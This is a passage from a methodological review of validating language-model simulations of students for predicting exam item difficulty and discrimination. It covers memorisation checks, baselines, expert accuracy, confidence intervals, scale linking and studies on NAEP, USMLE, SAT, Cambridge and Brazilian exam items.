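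### Memorised items and statistics

A model may have memorised an item's text, answer or published statistics. Memorised answers will probably make its simulated students succeed too often, and memorised statistics let it reproduce the human result without predicting anything. In either case, its performance on old items is a poor guide to its performance on new ones.

NAEP's items are public, so models may have been trained on them and their results. The models that Acquaye and colleagues tested could not reproduce the published percentages, but the prompt did not mention NAEP, and a model might recall more if it did. NAEP also stores the percentages separately from the item texts, which makes it less likely that a model's training data contained the two together.

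*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes a more thorough test of whether models remember published survey results. The researchers named the survey, the year's wave and the question, and allowed the models to answer "unknown". The models did so all 180 times. When the researchers required an answer, accuracy improved by 0.54 points in one comparison and 1.57 in another, which suggests that the models may have remembered something. A developer could repeat the NAEP check with the name and year in the prompt and no option to decline.

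The other evidence from NAEP is mixed. Acquaye's team found that their role-play method did much better on NAEP questions than on Eedi's. The models may have memorised the NAEP items, but other differences between the two sets of questions could also explain the gap. Säuberli and colleagues also used public NAEP items and found mostly weak correlations, so exposure to the items is not enough for good predictions.

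Several tests can show whether a model has seen the items themselves:

- **Web search.** *BenchMarker* searches for the question together with its answer, then has a language model judge whether any of the pages found contain the item. Pages that contain only the relevant facts do not count.
- **Completing the text.** *KMMMU* (2026), a study of Korean exam questions, gave models the first 35% of a question and asked for the rest, with and without the exam's name and year. The researchers left out short questions, which often open with stock instructions that reveal little about memory.
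- **Recall by number.** *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) gave models the name of a psychological questionnaire and an item's number, asked for the item's text and measured how close the reply was in meaning.
- **Rewording.** *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares a model's success on the original item with its success on a paraphrase that tests the same skill. If the model does clearly better on the original, it has probably memorised the wording.

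Whether a model has seen a question before is easier to judge when it reproduces the question than when it fails to. In the Korean study, the models usually did not try to continue the questions faithfully, so their failure to reproduce them is only weak evidence that they had not seen them. Rewording can make an item easier or harder, so an expert should check each reworded version.

The best protection against memorisation is to use items that have never been public. The PANCE difficulties were unpublished, and Xiong's team got similar results on them and on the public USMLE items, so memorisation probably does not explain most of the models' success. Items written after the model's training data ends are the next best, although a new item may closely resemble an older public one. Few researchers take this precaution. Hullman and her co-authors cite a review of 53 studies that compared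 language models with human subjects, and only one of those studies tested the models on new material.

### Sending secret items to an outside service

Unpublished items are also the ones that a testing body least wants to share. Using a commercial model usually means sending the text of each item to another company, which may store it, let its staff read it or use it to train later models, depending on the contract. If a live item leaks, some candidates gain an unfair advantage and the programme has to replace the item. Once an item has entered a model's training data, it is no longer suitable for validating that model.

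This concern also affects the published evidence. Säuberli's team used only public data because high-stakes item banks are usually confidential, so the items researchers can most easily study are also the most likely to be in models' training data.

Xiong and his co-authors ran their open models on a university's own platform, without sending items elsewhere. They got approval from the organisation that owns the PANCE items to compare these models with Claude Opus 5, a commercial model. The best combinations of open-model results ranked the held-out items about as well as Claude did, with correlations within 0.01 of Claude's on both exams. The comparison somewhat favours the open models, because a regression trained on old items combined their results. The true differences could also be as large as about 0.1 in either direction. Even so, a testing body can first compare open and commercial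 models on retired items, and consider sending secret items to the commercial model only if it is clearly better.

### Simple baselines

A model's accuracy means little unless the developer knows how well a simpler method does on the same items. The simplest baseline assigns every item the average difficulty of similar old items. Its RMSE is about equal to the standard deviation of the items' difficulties. A model that does no better is useless for estimating difficulty, even if it ranks the items fairly well.

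The next baseline uses features that a program can count. Xiong's team used the length of the question and its options, the number of options, whether there was an image and, for USMLE, the stage of the exam. These features alone gave a rank correlation of 0.23 on USMLE and 0.10 on PANCE. The USMLE figure nearly equals the 0.25 achieved by the winner of the 17-team 2024 competition on the same items. Adding the language models' results raised the USMLE correlation to 0.45 but reduced the RMSE only from 0.299 to 0.280. Another useful baseline for a developer with a large item bank is to copy the difficulty of the most similar old item. On reading items, this worked almost as well as a trained model.

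Säuberli and colleagues compared how closely models and a baseline matched students' choices among the options. The baseline gives the right answer the same probability on every item and splits the rest evenly among the distractors. Only a few very large models did significantly better than the baseline, and only on lower-intermediate English reading items.

### How accurate experts are

Many testing programmes already ask experts how hard a new item will be, so a model that does better could be useful even if it is far from perfect. But the experts are a low standard to beat. *How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?* (Benton, 2020) used data on six mathematics papers for the GCSE, an exam pupils in England usually take at 16. More than 5,000 candidates had sat each paper, and judges had compared pairs of items. The strength of the correlation between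 judged difficulty and facility ranged from 0.26 to 0.57.

Benton then tried predicting the facilities from the marks of a single randomly chosen candidate. On most papers, this worked about as well on average as the experts' judgements, and using five candidates' marks almost always worked better. Predictions of an item's facility from the judgements were typically off by about 20 percentage points, compared with about 22 for guessing the paper's average.

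Correlations can hide this because they rise with the spread of difficulty in the test. Benton's formula for the typical error is:

error = SD × √((1 − r²)(n − 1) / (n − 2))

Here SD is the standard deviation of the facilities, r is the correlation and n is the number of items. With many items, an SD of 22 points and a correlation of 0.50, the error is about 19 points. Adding a few very easy items would raise the correlation without improving the predictions for the other items.

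Earlier studies show the same effect. In *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*, Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014) argue that experts judge difficulty better by comparing items than by rating them one at a time. According to Benton, their judges reached a correlation of about 0.79 on mathematics items from the SAT, a US college admission test, with a typical error of 18.9 points. On a British test for the road haulage industry, the correlation was only 0.18, but the error was smaller, at 16.9 points, because the items varied much less in difficulty.

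Training experts does not reliably improve their estimates of item statistics. In *Subject Matter Experts' Assessment of Item Statistics* (1981), experts trained at length on an English writing test and still fell well short of high accuracy on both difficulty and discrimination. Kolesnikova's team reviewed this literature and found correlations between experts' estimates and real difficulty from about 0 to 0.9. Pooling several experts' estimates often helps. The three language models in the team's project had average correlations of 0.63 to 0.67 across all set-ups. This is within the range for individual experts, but the experts in the review had judged different items.

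Zotos and his co-authors compared people and models directly on 112 unpublished true/false questions from two university courses. The table shows errors in predicting facility, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Prediction | Neural networks: RMSE | Rank correlation | Machine learning: RMSE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average facility | 0.174 | – | 0.126 | – |
| Three professors | 0.184 to 0.336 | −0.01 to 0.21 | 0.185 to 0.357 | 0.06 to 0.24 |
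| Gemini 2.5, one question at a time | 0.192 | 0.28 | 0.165 | 0.35 |

Gemini ranked the questions better than any of the professors, which supports the paper's title. But Gemini and all three professors had larger errors than the simple average. The average had the advantage of being based on other questions in the same exams, whereas the professors and Gemini saw the result for only one example. The researchers calculated the average's error on only 11 or 12 held-out questions per course, so the comparison is rough. None of the professors had taught these courses, and people who know the students might do better.

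For a fairer test, a developer can ask the programme's own item writers to judge the validation items. The professors needed an average of two and a quarter hours for all 112 questions, so this baseline takes little time to collect.

A model meant to replace a pilot should be compared with a pilot on how well it predicts item difficulty in the live test. England's Standards and Testing Agency tries out its primary-school items on about 1,000 pupils. For the 2017 mathematics test, Benton reports a correlation of 0.976 between item difficulties in the trial and in the live test.

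### How precise a correlation is

Fisher's transformation gives the uncertainty of a correlation. It converts the correlation r into a value z whose error is roughly normal and depends only on the number of items, n:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

standard error of z = 1 / √(n − 3)

The 95% interval is z plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The developer converts each end back to a correlation using r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1).

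In the trial that gave each simulated student a list of skills, the rank correlation between simulated and human difficulty was 0.86 on 15 items when all skill profiles were equally likely. Fisher's transformation gives z = 1.29, with a standard error of 1 / √12, or 0.29. The 95% interval is therefore 0.73 to 1.86 for z and 0.62 to 0.95 for the correlation, so the true correlation could be mediocre or excellent.

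| Correlation | Items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 15 | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 0.60 to 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 100 | 0.65 to 0.82 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 0.68 to 0.80 |

A correlation of 0.75 on 200 items is therefore stronger evidence than 0.86 on 15. Simulating more students would not narrow these intervals, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of items. The formula gives intervals that are slightly too narrow for rank correlations. The error is larger when several items share a reading passage, because those items are not independent.

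Bootstrapping is an alternative that needs no formula. A program draws items from the validation set at random, with repeats, until it has a sample of the original size. It calculates the correlation, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For their best PANCE result, a correlation of 0.494 on 158 items, Xiong and colleagues obtained an interval of 0.37 to 0.61. Fisher's formula gives 0.37 to 0.60.

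To compare two methods, the developer should calculate both correlations on each resampled set and look at the difference. On PANCE, adding the models' own answers to their comparisons of items raised the correlation from 0.45 to 0.48. The interval for the gain ran from −0.015 to 0.077, so the extra step may add nothing.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

These intervals assume that the developer chose the method before seeing the results. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts on the same 30 items, and each prompt has a true correlation of 0.50 with human difficulty. If the prompts' errors were independent, the highest of the 20 observed correlations would average about 0.72, or about 0.59 with 200 items. The real inflation is usually smaller, because prompts that share a model and a set of items tend to make similar errors.

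Kolesnikova's project shows how much choice a developer has. It tested every combination of three models, six topics and eight ways of asking, which produced 144 correlations. For word problems, the average correlation across models ranged from 0.25 for the worst way of asking to 0.65 for the best. The researchers reported all the combinations, but a developer who tried them all and reported only the best would mislead readers.

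The most impressive figure from Zotos's team needs the same caution. The researchers also trained nine prediction methods for each course, using the uncertainty of language models, the words in the question or both. For the neural networks course, the methods' rank correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.85 on 12 held-out questions. Fisher's formula gives the best one a confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.96, without adjusting for the fact that it was picked as the best of nine. The same method reached 0.49 on the machine learning questions, where a different method did best.

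The items set aside in step 2 solve this problem if the developer uses them only once. Xiong's team tested six models and picked the one that compared items best. On the held-out items, that model's comparisons combined with the simple text features reached correlations of 0.43 and 0.45, about the same as the comparisons alone had reached on the items used to pick the model. Picking the best model had hardly inflated the result, probably because the team chose among few models and used several hundred items. A developer who changes the prompt after seeing the held-out results needs a new set of held-out items.

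### The order of checks

The developer should start with the checks that need the least student data and are most likely to rule a method out. The first check needs none, and later ones need larger and more detailed samples.

| Check | Human data needed | Why a failure matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Variation in answers | None | If all simulated students answer alike, there is nothing to calibrate |
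| 2. Level and spread of ability | Distribution of total scores | The simulated class does not represent the intended students |
| 3. Order of difficulty | Facility of each item | The results cannot even be used to sort drafts |
| 4. Absolute difficulty | Difficulties on the test's scale | The estimates cannot be used for calibration |
| 5. Discrimination and distractors | Individual answers and option choices | The model will miss faults that a pilot would catch |
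| 6. Groups of students | Answers from enough students in each group | The model may misjudge items for some groups |
| 7. Same decisions | The complete pilot results and what developers did with them | Developers would keep or reject different items |

An hour of testing would be enough to show that several methods fail the first check. Gemini 3.0 Flash, for example, would have failed it in the fraction trial when it was given no skill profiles. If a method gives a single prediction for each item, such as a direct rating, there are no simulated students to check, so the developer can start at the third row. A developer who only wants to rank drafts can stop after the third check.

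More demanding uses still require the later checks, even if the model passes the early ones. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate, but the errors were related to the variable the researchers were studying. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Similarly, a model can predict difficulty well for students overall but still be consistently wrong about one group.

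## Checking the spread of ability and the difficulty of items

Before comparing item difficulties, a developer should find out how able the simulated students are. If they answer like the top 1% of eighth-graders, nearly every item will look easy, and their few mistakes will be a poor guide to which items are harder.

### Placing simulated students on the human scale

To measure a simulated student's ability, the developer keeps the item difficulties fixed at the values estimated from human students and estimates only the ability, θ, from the simulated student's answers. Suppose every item has difficulty b = 0, so that an average student has a 50% chance on each, and a model answers 80% of them correctly. Under the Rasch model, its ability is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39 logits above the average student. If students' abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the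 model is at the 92nd percentile.

*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) used this approach to place 11 models on the NAEP scale. It used 489 multiple-choice items without pictures or tables, 249 in mathematics and 240 in reading, from grades 4, 8 and 12. It converted NAEP's published share of correct answers for each item, p, to a difficulty, b = ln((1 − p) / p), so an item that 70% of students get right has b = −0.85.

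A model's percentile among students depends on the assumed spread of student ability. A model 2 logits above the average student is at the 98th percentile if the standard deviation is 1 logit, but at the 91st if it is 1.5.

When the models simply answered the questions, the strong general-purpose ones outperformed the average student in both subjects at every grade. OpenAI's o3-mini scored between the 87th and 99th percentiles. In grade 4 mathematics, all 11 models scored above the average student, the lowest at the 64th percentile, so a class made up of these models would have no below-average students on that test. Some models did score near the average, but only because they were weak in the subject. Qwen2.5-Math, which its developers trained for mathematics, scored at the 43rd percentile in grade 12 reading and the 98th in grade 12 mathematics.

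The researchers then told the models to act as an average student in the grade, using three increasingly detailed prompts. The table shows the percentiles for five models. A perfect imitation would be at the 50th percentile in every case.

| Model | Range without the instruction | Maths 4 | Maths 8 | Maths 12 | Reading 4 | Reading 8 | Reading 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86.7–99.3 | 98.3 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 98.2 | 86.8 |
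| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 65.1–99.9 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 98.4 | 24.5 | 53.3 | 58.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.3–99.7 | 44.7 | 11.7 | 45.5 | 61.8 | 65.9 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.9–99.6 | 18.5 | 22.5 | 30.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 30.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5–94.3 | 58.9 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 55.5 |

The instruction had almost no effect on o3-mini and far too much on Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from the 98th percentile in grade 4 reading to the 5th, roughly the level of random guessing. LearnLM-1.5-Pro, which Google trained on teaching material, was no more reliable than the general models. Srivatsa and his co-authors conclude that no combination of model and prompt matched the average student across subjects and grades. Mistral-7B came closest, staying within about half a logit of the average student on all six tests. A difference of half a logit would raise a 50% chance of success to 62%.

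The most detailed prompt instructed the model to consider whether an average student would probably answer the item correctly and, if not, to choose the most likely wrong answer. This prompt changed the scores most but did not always bring them closer to the average. It is also flawed because it turns every item into a yes-or-no decision. Suppose a model correctly estimates that 60% of students can solve one item and 40% another. If it follows the prompt, its average student always gets the easier item right and the harder one wrong, so a gap of 20 percentage points becomes a gap of 100.

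Srivatsa and colleagues suggest some minimum checks for a simulated student. Its ability should be within 1 logit of the grade's average and should rise from grade to grade, and the prompt should work equally well in every grade. The 1-logit limit is generous, because it runs from the 16th to the 84th percentile. A simulated class that was 1 logit too strong would have a 73% success rate on an item that half of real students can solve. Percentiles within each grade can't show whether ability rises, because a perfect simulation would be at the 50th percentile in every grade. A developer instead needs items that students in several grades have answered, and NAEP's published results cover each item only in its own grade.

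A simulated class also needs both weak and strong students, so matching the average is not enough. When Zhou and colleagues gave their models no skill profiles, the standard deviation of simulated ability was as low as 0.03, compared with 1 for the real students. A developer should therefore compare the whole distribution of simulated total scores with that of real students, not just the averages.

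### Why nearly perfect answers reveal little about difficulty

Suppose all 300 students in a simulated class have an ability of 4 logits. The table shows how they would do on three items of very different difficulty.

| Item difficulty (b) | Average real student (θ = 0) | Simulated student (θ = 4) | Expected wrong answers from 300 simulated students |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 99.8% | 0.7 |
| 0 | 50% | 98.2% | 5 |
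| 2 | 12% | 88.1% | 36 |

The easy item and the average one are 38 percentage points apart for an average student but fewer than 2 points apart for the simulated class, where a few careless errors would be enough to reverse their order.

If every simulated student solves an item, the Rasch model has no finite estimate of its difficulty, because a difficulty of −5 fits the answers better than −4, and −10 fits better still. An item that 90% of real students can solve looks the same as one that only 30% can solve if the simulated students all solve both. Some programs avoid infinite estimates by assuming in advance what difficulties are likely, but the estimate for such an item then comes mostly from that assumption.

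The standard error shows how quickly the information disappears. For N students of the same known ability, each with probability P of success, it is:

standard error of b = 1 / √(N × P × (1 − P))

With 300 students, the standard error is 0.12 logits when P is 50%, 0.58 when P is 99% and 1.8 when P is 99.9%. Running the model more often reduces the standard error, but this only measures more precisely how hard the items are for the model, not for students.

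Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found that items almost every model solves are common. They gave 21 models 667 items from the USMLE medical exam, 793 Cambridge English reading items, and 1,338 reading and writing items and 1,385 mathematics items from the SAT. Of the medical items, 76% were solved by at least 19 models. When every test taker answers every item, an item's Rasch difficulty depends only on how many of them get it right, so these items could have only three different difficulty values, for 19, 20 or 21 correct answers. Even among the third of medical items that were hardest for people, 70% were solved by at least 19 models. On the other tests, the equivalent figures were between 22% and 32%.

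Telling the models to act as weak students barely changed this. GPT-5 answered 97.6% of the SAT reading and writing items correctly as itself and 97.8% as a weak student. Qwen2.5-7B, which had dropped by up to 93 percentile points on the NAEP items, changed by about 1 percentage point on each of the four tests. Li's team deliberately did not describe in detail what a weak student can do, so their result is strong evidence against vague instructions but has less bearing on prompts that list specific missing skills.

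### Ratings and mistakes compared with students' results

When models answer every item correctly, a developer can ask them to rate the items' difficulty instead. Li and colleagues gave the models each item with its correct answer and asked how difficult the item was. They also fitted a Rasch model to the 21 models' right and wrong answers. The table shows the rank correlation of each estimate with the items' difficulty for humans.

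| Estimate | USMLE | Cambridge | SAT reading and writing | SAT mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, mean of 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Ratings, GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Ratings, GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Models' own mistakes | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

Over all models and tests, the mean correlation for ratings was 0.28. The models' mistakes matched human difficulty about as well as a typical model's ratings did, but clearly less well than the ratings of a good rater such as GPT-4.1, so a developer who can choose the rater still has good reason to prefer ratings. Li and his co-authors conclude that the mistakes match human difficulty even less well than the models' ratings do, which is a broader claim than their figures support.

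The ratings also clustered in a narrow range and were mostly too low. They correlated more strongly with one another than with the students' results, especially among the more capable models. So even if three models all rate an item as easy, this is weak evidence that students will find it easy.

For the same reason, adding models to an average has limited value. On SAT mathematics, the best single model reached a correlation of 0.56. Averaging the best 14 models raised this to 0.66, and adding weaker models then lowered it. On the medical items, adding models reduced the correlation from the start. The researchers used the students' results to choose the order in which they added models, so a developer with new items should expect less.

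Averaging one model's ratings over several prompts was more dependable. Li's team averaged the ratings from a plain prompt and three others that asked the model to take the view of a weak, average or strong student. This raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. They attribute the gain to random errors cancelling out, since no single role improved the ratings consistently.

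A model's difficulty ratings were also only weakly related to which items it got wrong. When one item that a model got wrong was paired with one it got right, the model rated the missed item as harder only 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Converting the model's difficulties to the human scale

A correlation does not depend on where a scale starts or how spread out its values are, so a model can put every item in the right order and still make large errors in estimating difficulty. The table shows an invented example with five anchor items.

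| Anchor item | Human difficulty | Model's difficulty | Model's difficulty after linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| 2 | −1 | −3.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | −2.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

The correlation is exactly 1, but the model's difficulty values are 2 to 4 logits too low, with an RMSE of about 3.1. An average student has a 50% chance of answering item 3 correctly, whereas the model's value implies a 95% chance.

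To link the scales, the developer calculates a slope A and a constant B from the means and standard deviations (SD) of the anchor difficulties:

A = SD of human values / SD of model values = 1.41 / 0.71 = 2

B = human mean − A × model mean = 0 − 2 × (−3) = 6

The linked difficulty is therefore 2b + 6, where b is the model's value. In this example, the linking removes all of the error. Just adding 3 to every value would reduce the RMSE only to 0.7, because the values would still be too close together.

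Real anchor items never line up this well, and linking can make the errors larger. Stretching the model's difficulties to match the spread of the human ones also stretches the model's errors. If r is the correlation between the two sets of difficulties, the RMSE after linking is SD × √(2(1 − r)), where SD is the standard deviation of the human difficulties. The developer can instead fit a regression, which multiplies the linking slope by r and has an RMSE of SD × √(1 − r²). The table gives both errors as multiples of the SD, which is the error from assigning every item the average difficulty.

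| Correlation (r) | RMSE after linking | RMSE after regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

At a correlation of 0.5, linked difficulties are no more accurate than giving every item the average difficulty, and below that they are worse. Most of the ratings Li's team collected have correlations in this range. Regression is safer for individual estimates, but it pulls them towards the average, so a test built from them would contain both harder and easier items than the developer expected.

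### Items that linking cannot repair

Suppose the developer now adds an item that many students get wrong because of a common misconception. The model rates it as easy, at −3.5, and the linking rule converts this to −1. When students take the item, its difficulty is +1. The developer predicted that an average student had a 73% chance of success, but the real chance is 27%.

A better linking rule would not have helped. Anchor item 2 has the same model difficulty as the new item, −3.5, and its human difficulty is −1. Any rule that uses only the model's value must assign both items the same difficulty. The problem is also hard to detect from the correlation, which is still 0.85 when the new item is added to the five anchors.

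La Hadi, Alibasa and colleagues' *The “Easy Trap”* (2026) found items like this in a basic arithmetic test that 770 second-year undergraduates took at an Indonesian university. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.2 and Microsoft Copilot each rated the test's 32 items five times for difficulty, from 1 to 100. Their ratings had fairly good rank correlations with the IRT difficulties, between 0.52 and 0.70, but the models badly underestimated the difficulty of several of the 11 fraction items. The table shows the five worst cases.

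| Item | Students correct | Common wrong answers | Mean rating (1–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ÷ ½ | 34% | 50, 100 | 12 |
| Estimate 12/13 + 7/8 | 38% | 19, 21 | 13 |
| 2 3/5 + 1 2/3 | 43% | 3 5/8, 3 8/15 | 17 |
| 2/3 − 3/5 | 45% | 1/2, 1/5 | 15 |
| 12/15 ÷ 4/15 | 55% | 3/15, 1/5 | 13 |

The wrong answers show what the students were thinking. Those who answered 50 to the first item had halved 100 instead of dividing it by a half. In the second item, both fractions are close to 1, so the sum is close to 2. Some students instead added the numerators to get 19 or the denominators to get 21.

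All 20 ratings of 100 ÷ ½ were between 6 and 18, so repeating the question would not have exposed the problem.

La Hadi and colleagues argue that the models rate items by how early schools teach a topic and how simple the procedure is, and overlook the misconceptions that students still have years later. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it, for example by describing common misconceptions in the prompt. They wanted a prompt like one a teacher might write. All the students came from one university, so the size of the error may differ elsewhere.

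To find this kind of error, a developer can list the anchor items with the largest gaps after linking and check what they have in common. If the fraction items all come out about 1.5 logits too easy, and there are enough of them, the developer can link fractions separately. This works only for topics that already have anchors.

### Order and absolute difficulty in Brazil's entrance exam

*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* shows both problems on a much larger set of items. The researchers asked ten models to rate 1,031 items from Brazil's national university entrance exam, using up to eight prompts per model, and compared the ratings with the official IRT difficulties (b). They converted the official difficulties to a scale from 1 to 10, on which 1.5 points equal one unit of b.

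All ten models underestimated the difficulty. OpenAI's o3 was the furthest off, by about 3 points, or 2 units of b. The researchers then used some of the items to calculate one constant for each model and added it to the model's ratings of the rest. The table shows the results for five models across all their prompts.

| Model | RMSE before the shift | RMSE after the shift | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
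| o3 | 3.53 | 1.80 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 2.79 | 2.17 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.28 | 1.96 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.13 | 1.75 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.03 | 1.57 | 0.17 |
| Average difficulty for every item | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0 |

The shift nearly halved o3's error. It cannot change the order of the items. But every model was still less accurate than the simple average. Allowing the slope to change as well reduced the RMSE by a further 0.3 to 0.9 points for most models, which would bring many of them close to the average's 1.19.

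The errors could not have been much lower. The best combination of model and prompt, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a rank correlation of 0.37. If the ordinary correlation was similar, the regression formula gives an RMSE of about 1.11, only 7% lower than the RMSE from predicting the average difficulty for every item.

With each model using its best prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had the lowest RMSE before any correction, 1.40, but its rank correlation was only 0.10. Its ratings stayed near the middle of the scale, which avoids large errors but does not help sort draft questions.

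Mathematics and the natural sciences accounted for most of the largest underestimates, so one constant for the whole exam would not suit every subject. The researchers replaced diagrams and graphs with written descriptions, and errors were usually larger on those items. In mathematics, items with pictures were easier for students than the others, but the models rated both kinds about the same. The models also worked from English translations, so some of the error may come from how the researchers prepared the items. A model given images of the original pages might do better.

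### Whether stronger models do better

The evidence on whether stronger models work better looks contradictory, partly because researchers have used models in different ways. When models simply answer the items, greater ability is a disadvantage, because a model that makes no mistakes provides no information about difficulty. Ability can also be a disadvantage in vague role-play, where Acquaye and colleagues found that models better at mathematics were often worse at simulating students. But Zhou and colleagues report that, with detailed skill profiles, the strongest results came from Gemini models that reasoned before answering.

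Li and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are not reliably better at rating difficulty, but their figures suggest that ability helps up to a point. Ranking the 21 models by how many items they answered correctly, and again by how well their ratings matched human difficulty, gives two rankings with a correlation of about 0.86. The ratings from the weakest model, Llama-2-7B, had an average correlation of just 0.04 with human difficulty. But among the nine models that answered more than 90% of the items correctly, the two rankings have a correlation of only about 0.2, so once a model can solve most of a test, its score is a poor guide to how well it will rate the items.

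The Brazilian results follow a similar pattern. The two lowest rank correlations came from small models, but Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, matched o3 at 0.31.

The benefit of a stronger model also seems to depend on the subject. On the medical items, the rank correlation of OpenAI's models rose from 0.09 for GPT-3.5 to 0.19 for GPT-4o, 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for GPT-5. Claude Opus 5 reached 0.44 when Xiong and colleagues tested it on 201 of the same items with a different prompt. On SAT mathematics, however, the correlation was 0.40 for GPT-3.5, 0.55 for GPT-4o and only 0.25 for GPT-5. A likely explanation is that judging a medical item takes specialist knowledge that older models lacked, whereas even fairly weak models can follow school mathematics, so the hard part of judging those items is knowing where students go wrong.

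In the trial by Wang and colleagues, the GPT-5 models that did worse than GPT-4.1 identified easy items well but hard ones extremely poorly. This result and the one from Li's team are not independent, since the two groups share several members and apparently used the same SAT reading and writing items. Wang's team also trained ConvBERT, a much smaller language model, on about 1,000 items with known difficulty levels. Its agreement with the real levels was 0.63, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4.1 at its best setting, so data from students may help more than a stronger model.

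Larger models may be more useful once they are trained on students' answers. Ormerod got the most encouraging results from the larger models he trained, and he expects accuracy to improve as the underlying models improve.

Most of these comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, and the result for Claude Opus 5 shows that newer models can do better on at least some exams. But that result covers only how the items rank by difficulty, and a strong model's difficulty estimates may need a larger correction, as o3's did. A developer should therefore test several current models on the programme's own anchor items and choose between them using both the rank correlation and the error that remains after linking or regression.

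## Checking discrimination, wrong answers and rating categories

A model that predicts difficulty well may still miss a bad item, because an item can be hard for the wrong reason. Suppose 200 students take two items, and half of them get each one right. On the first item, 80 of the 100 stronger students and 20 of the 100 weaker ones answer correctly. On the second, 50 students in each group do, perhaps because the wording is so confusing that everyone guesses between two options. The items are equally difficult, but the correlation between answering correctly and being in the stronger group is 0.60 for the first and zero for the second. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which presents a dataset for research on student learning, names unclear wording and irrelevant knowledge requirements as common causes of weak discrimination.

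### Asking a model to predict discrimination

In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict an item's discrimination from its text. They used 793 Cambridge reading items with published discrimination values from pretests. They ran 42 models with four prompts each, for a total of 168 configurations. One prompt gave the model no role, and the other three told it to act as a weak, average or strong test taker. The model received the passage, question, options, right answer, CEFR level and an explanation of discrimination, and had to reply with a number between −1 and 1.

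The average discrimination of these items falls from 0.41 at level B1 to 0.24 at C2. A predictor based only on an item's level would therefore reach a rank correlation of about 0.27 across the whole set, even though it could not distinguish between two B1 items. To control for level, the researchers also compared items within each level.

Within levels, the median correlation across the 168 configurations was 0.012. The highest was 0.172, from GPT-5.5 in the role of a weak test taker, and this is somewhat inflated because it is the best of 168 results. Only 13 configurations had a 95% interval entirely above zero, compared with about four expected by chance.

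Showing the models some items with their real values did not help them rank items within a level. With four examples, GPT-5.5's correlation across all items rose from 0.13 to 0.26, but within levels it fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The model seems to have learned the usual range of values and the differences between levels from the examples. Most models also predicted values in a narrow positive range and rarely gave the very low or negative values that would point to a faulty item.

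### Calculating discrimination from the models' answers

Chen's team also treated the 168 configurations as test takers and calculated discrimination from their answers, much as a developer would after a human pilot:

1. Each configuration answers every item without seeing the key, and a program marks each answer 1 or 0.
2. For a given item, the program counts how many of the other items at the same level each configuration got right.
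3. It calculates the correlation between the marks on the item and these counts.
4. If every configuration got the item right, or every one got it wrong, the correlation has no defined value and the program records zero.

Suppose four configurations got 60, 80, 100 and 120 of the other items right. If only the two strongest answer the new item correctly, the correlation between success on that item and the score on the others is 0.89. If only those that scored 80 and 120 answer it correctly, the correlation is 0.45, and if only the two weakest do, it is −0.89.

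This measure had a within-level rank correlation of 0.231 with the human values, better than any of the direct predictions. A pilot with 100 students would do far better. The human values have a standard deviation of about 0.13, and a pilot of that size would measure each one with a standard error of about 0.10, so its ranking would correlate at roughly 0.8 with the true one. The models' measure also estimated the values themselves less accurately than giving every item the average, with an RMSE of 0.270 compared with 0.133.

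Most of the signal came from differences between models. The correlation was 0.210 with all 42 models and no assigned roles, but averaged −0.006 with only the four prompts of a single model. Telling a model to be weak or strong barely changed its score. The average gap between the strong and weak roles was 0.56 percentage points, and only 8 of the 42 models got more items right at each step from weak to average to strong. The measure therefore shows which items separate strong models from weak ones, and these overlap only slightly with the items that separate strong readers from weak ones.

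The measure may still help reviewers decide which items to read first. Of the 793 items, 103 had a human discrimination of 0.20 or less. If reviewers read the 159 items with the lowest estimates, about a fifth of the total, they would find 42 of these weak items, compared with about 21 in a random fifth. They would also read 117 items with acceptable discrimination and miss 61 weak ones.

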